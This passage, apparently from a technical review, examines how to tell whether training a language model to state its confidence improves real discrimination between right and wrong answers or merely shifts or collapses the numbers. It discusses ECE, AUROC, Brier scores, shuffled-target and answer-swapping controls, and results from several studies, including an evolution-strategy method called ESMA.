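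Repeated values distort this kind of measure too. Dai and Wang tried cutoffs of 90% and 95%, counting only confidences above the cutoff as high. Raising the cutoff from 90% to 95% reclassifies every answer marked exactly 95% from high to low, which is 42% of GPT-5.2's answers. If a collapsed model puts every answer above the cutoff, $H$ and $F$ are both 1 and the formula is undefined, so researchers usually add 0.5 to each of the four counts of right and wrong answers with high and low confidence. With 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, this correction gives a constant confidence a sensitivity of 0.68 instead of zero. AUROC avoids this problem if ties count as half.

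### Could a lookup table do the same?

If ECE falls and AUROC stays the same, training may only have shifted the model's confidence scores. To check, researchers fit isotonic regression, as Gupta did, to the old model's results on one set of questions. They then compare the corrected old model with the trained model on another set.

In the 1,000-question example, relabeling the old model's 70% confidence outputs as 95% and its 45% outputs as 70% gives it exactly the same scores as the successfully trained model. A lookup table with two entries would therefore have worked as well as the training. The collapsed model has a worse Brier score than the relabeled old model.

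The comparison is confounded unless both models give the same answers, because a change in accuracy also changes the Brier score. Researchers can avoid this by having both models rate their confidence in one fixed set of answers. Cacioli suggests training the model to repeat its old answers word for word and add only a new confidence rating.

### A collapsed number or a lost signal?

A model can print the same confidence score every time and still have useful information about its answers in its token probabilities. Suppose it gives "95" a probability of 0.9 on an easy question and 0.6 on a hard one, with the rest on "80". If it always writes its most likely number, it writes 95 both times. But the probability-weighted average of the two numbers is 93.5 for the easy question and 89 for the hard one. Anyone with access to the token probabilities can recover this ranking without retraining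 the model.

Merdjanovska and colleagues did this by weighting each possible digit by its probability. On SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is positive or negative, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidences, and more than half of them were exactly 95%. The weighted confidences took at least 630 distinct values on every dataset. To reach 98% accuracy on SST-2, a user of the stated confidences has to reject 39.7% of the answers, because the next lower threshold gives slightly less than 98%. With the weighted confidences, the user has to reject only 28.1%.

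Overall discrimination improved much less, with average AUROC rising from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE stayed at about 0.23. Most of the benefit was a finer choice of thresholds. Fan and colleagues found a larger gain with the same idea in a model trained with DCPO, so the amount of hidden information varies.

Signals elsewhere in the model can be much stronger than its stated confidence. Before Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of its first answer token and 0.837 for a linear probe of its middle layer. If signals like these survive a collapse, the model still represents its uncertainty but no longer reports it, and better training or a different readout may fix the problem. No readout will help if these signals also fall to 0.5.

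These probabilities depend heavily on the prompt. Kim and Kang took fixed answers from five open models on four datasets and measured their token probabilities after different prompts. Average AUROC was 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answers. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so it looks better than internal confidence with the first prompt and worse with the second. A comparison before and after training should therefore use the prompt that produced the answers.

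### Harder questions and swapped answers

The simplest new inputs to try are easier and harder tests. If accuracy changes a lot between them and average confidence hardly moves, as with the RLCR model on the two mathematics tests, a good ECE on either one may be a coincidence. This check doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, but a model can pass it by basing its confidence only on how hard the question looks, and not on its own answer.

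A high AUROC also doesn't show that a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers to the same question. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated questions whose chance of a right answer was spread evenly between 0 and 1, with ten answers to each. One confidence estimator reported each question's true chance of success, so it gave every answer to a question the same confidence, whether right or wrong. It still had an AUROC of 0.83, with an ECE of 0.01 and a Brier score of 0.17.

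Such an estimator would be very useful for deciding which questions to send to a person, so Xia and colleagues go too far in calling it uninformative in practice. But it couldn't choose between two candidate answers or detect an error on an easy question.

Changing the answer while keeping the question the same distinguishes a collapsed model from a calibrated one. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) gave Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B different answers to the same question and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each confidence value. For many pairs of answers, the two distributions were almost identical, so the models' confidence depended far more on the question than on the answer.

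Kim and Kang tested the same thing with stated confidence. They inserted either the correct answer or another model's wrong answer to the same question, and let the model write only the probability. The correct answer received 5.6 percentage points more confidence on average. It received more in about 32% of the pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.55 within questions, compared with 0.70 for the models' own answers across questions. Much of the across-question AUROC therefore probably came from telling hard questions from easy ones.

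Tests that swap answers need their own controls. Kim and Kang found that models' confidence in a correct answer rose 11 points when it was in the dataset's standard spelling instead of another accepted one. The models were also 4 points more confident in their own wrong answers than in other models' wrong answers. As a check, Kim and Kang inserted answers to unrelated questions, which received only 18% confidence on average. So the models did read the answers and could reject absurd ones, but they barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

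Seo and colleagues also trained models to do better. For each question, they paired a right answer with a wrong one that the model itself had produced. The loss pushed the two confidence distributions apart, favored higher confidence in the right answer, and encouraged the two average confidences to add up to 100%. The training questions all came from TriviaQA. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B and adds the Brier score of a constant confidence equal to the trained model's accuracy:

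| Test | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.219 → 0.062 | 0.527 → 0.774 | 0.253 → 0.163 | 0.203 |
| MMLU | 0.210 → 0.056 | 0.501 → 0.659 | 0.247 → 0.186 | 0.198 |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 0.391 → 0.119 | 0.509 → 0.578 | 0.404 → 0.258 | 0.249 |

Accuracy changed by about a point at most, so better answers can't explain the gains. On TriviaQA, the improvement is clearly real. On LogiQA, ECE fell by more than two thirds, but the trained model had a slightly worse Brier score than the constant. Most of the progress there came from lowering confidence overall, though ranking also improved slightly.

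The researchers also replaced the answer with meaningless padding. The untrained models remained highly confident even with no answer present, while the trained ones became much less confident. This supports the claim that training made confidence depend on the answer, but swapping answers is a stronger test because padding is such an odd input.

### Shuffled and balanced training targets

A second training run, with the same confidence targets shuffled among the questions, can show whether a gain depends on the link between questions and targets. Shuffling keeps the distribution of targets the same, so a model that only learns which numbers are common will do equally well. Any improvement in ECE that remains after shuffling came from the distribution alone.

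Cacioli ran this control on Gemma 3 4B, and only training on the real targets raised AUROC above chance. Both runs ended with a training loss of about 0.11 because the model could memorize either set of targets. The difference appeared only on new questions, so a low training loss is not evidence that a model has learned to judge its answers.

The control's result was less clear on MMLU, which wasn't part of the training data. AUROC was 0.616 with real targets and 0.523 with shuffled ones, but only 66 of the shuffled-target model's 498 responses were readable, compared with 470 for the real-target model. The 66 readable responses may not be typical, so the difference in AUROC is weak evidence.

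Shuffling also can't show what the model learned from the real targets. For 85% of the questions in Cacioli's training set, the model's ten sampled answers were either all right or all wrong. The model could have learned to recognize those two kinds of question. On test questions of medium difficulty, AUROC fell by 0.23 after training, which fits that explanation, but swapping answers would test it directly.

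Balancing the targets, as in CalibSFT's equal sampling, removes the shortcut of always writing a high number. But it also teaches the model an average confidence near 50%, which is too low for a test where it gets 90% right. ECE can therefore get worse even as discrimination improves, so AUROC is the better measure for this experiment.

The two controls work best together. This takes four training runs, with natural and balanced targets each used in real and shuffled order. If balanced targets help only in real order, the model needed examples of low confidence and learned when to use them. If they help equally in shuffled order, they only moved the peak of the model's confidence distribution.

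### Training that improved discrimination

Two further studies report enough to check whether their gains include better discrimination. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) used SFT on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They sampled several answers to each question and measured how often the most common answer appeared. They set the target confidence to the typical accuracy of answers with that level of agreement, then added random noise so that the model wouldn't memorize a handful of values.

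The results for GPT-4.1-mini are below. For each of the first three tests, the researchers trained a separate model on other questions from the same dataset. For the last three, they trained one model on those three datasets combined.

| Test | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (expert knowledge) | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.05 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.41 → 0.08 |
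| TruthfulQA | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 |

The first three rows rule out a collapse. Stated confidence clustered at values such as 85%, 90% and 95% before training and spread out afterward. AUROC rose, while accuracy stayed about the same.

The gains were smaller on unfamiliar subjects, and the rise in AUROC on LegalBench was not statistically significant. On TruthfulQA, discrimination improved but ECE worsened, the reverse of what happens in a collapse. ECE alone would have made this result look like a failure.

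Steyvers and colleagues also used a test without confidence numbers. The model saw two questions and had to choose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on numbers barely improved these choices, and training on choices didn't improve the numbers. So the models hadn't learned a general sense of certainty that they could express in either form. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks helped more, raising AUROC to 0.76 on TruthfulQA, 0.79 on MetaMedQA and 0.66 on LegalBench.

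*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) uses an evolution strategy called ESMA instead of SFT or preference training. ESMA makes many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy, and moves the original toward the copies that did best. Each copy answers a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, says "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it knows the answer. A right answer with "Yes" earns 2 points, a wrong answer with "Yes" earns 0, and any answer with "No" earns 1, so a model gains nothing by getting a question wrong on purpose.

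The simplest measure of success is how often "Yes" or "No" matches the correctness of the answer. The table compares it with the best constant reply, which is always "Yes" if accuracy is above 50% and always "No" otherwise:

| Model | Accuracy | Replies that match | Best constant reply | $d'_{\text{type 2}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 90.7% | 92.7% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 85.2% | 0.94 |
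| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 81.9% | 93.2% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before ESMA | 35.7% | 62.7% | 64.3% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after ESMA | 51.2% | 69.6% | 51.2% | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before ESMA | 53.7% | 49.6% | 53.7% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after ESMA | 55.6% | 67.7% | 55.6% | 0.89 |

Gemini has the highest share of matching replies, but it would have scored higher by always saying "Yes". Its figures imply that it said "Yes" to 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong. The small models beat the constant reply only after ESMA. Llama's accuracy rose by two points, so better answers explain little of its improvement. For three sizes of Qwen2.5, AUROC based on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" also rose, to about 0.75.

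Park and colleagues report that some of this carried over to other question sets and to languages other than English. They also tried a prompt, unseen in training, that let the model reply "I don't know" instead of answering. If "I don't know" counts as "No" and any other reply as "Yes", ESMA raised the share of matching replies from 60% to 78% for Qwen2.5 3B.

The evidence is much weaker for newly learned facts. The researchers taught Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about fictional events and then applied ESMA using ordinary trivia. On questions about the fictional events, sensitivity rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they interpret as the model consulting its own knowledge. But the model answered 51.09% of the questions correctly, and its "Yes" or "No" replies about whether it knew the answer matched its actual correctness only 48.97% of the time. Always saying "No" would have matched 48.91% of the time.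 If the model discriminated at all, its accuracy and match rate imply that it said "Yes" to at most about 3% of the questions. The high sensitivity score rests on those few replies, and the rest of the output had collapsed to "No".
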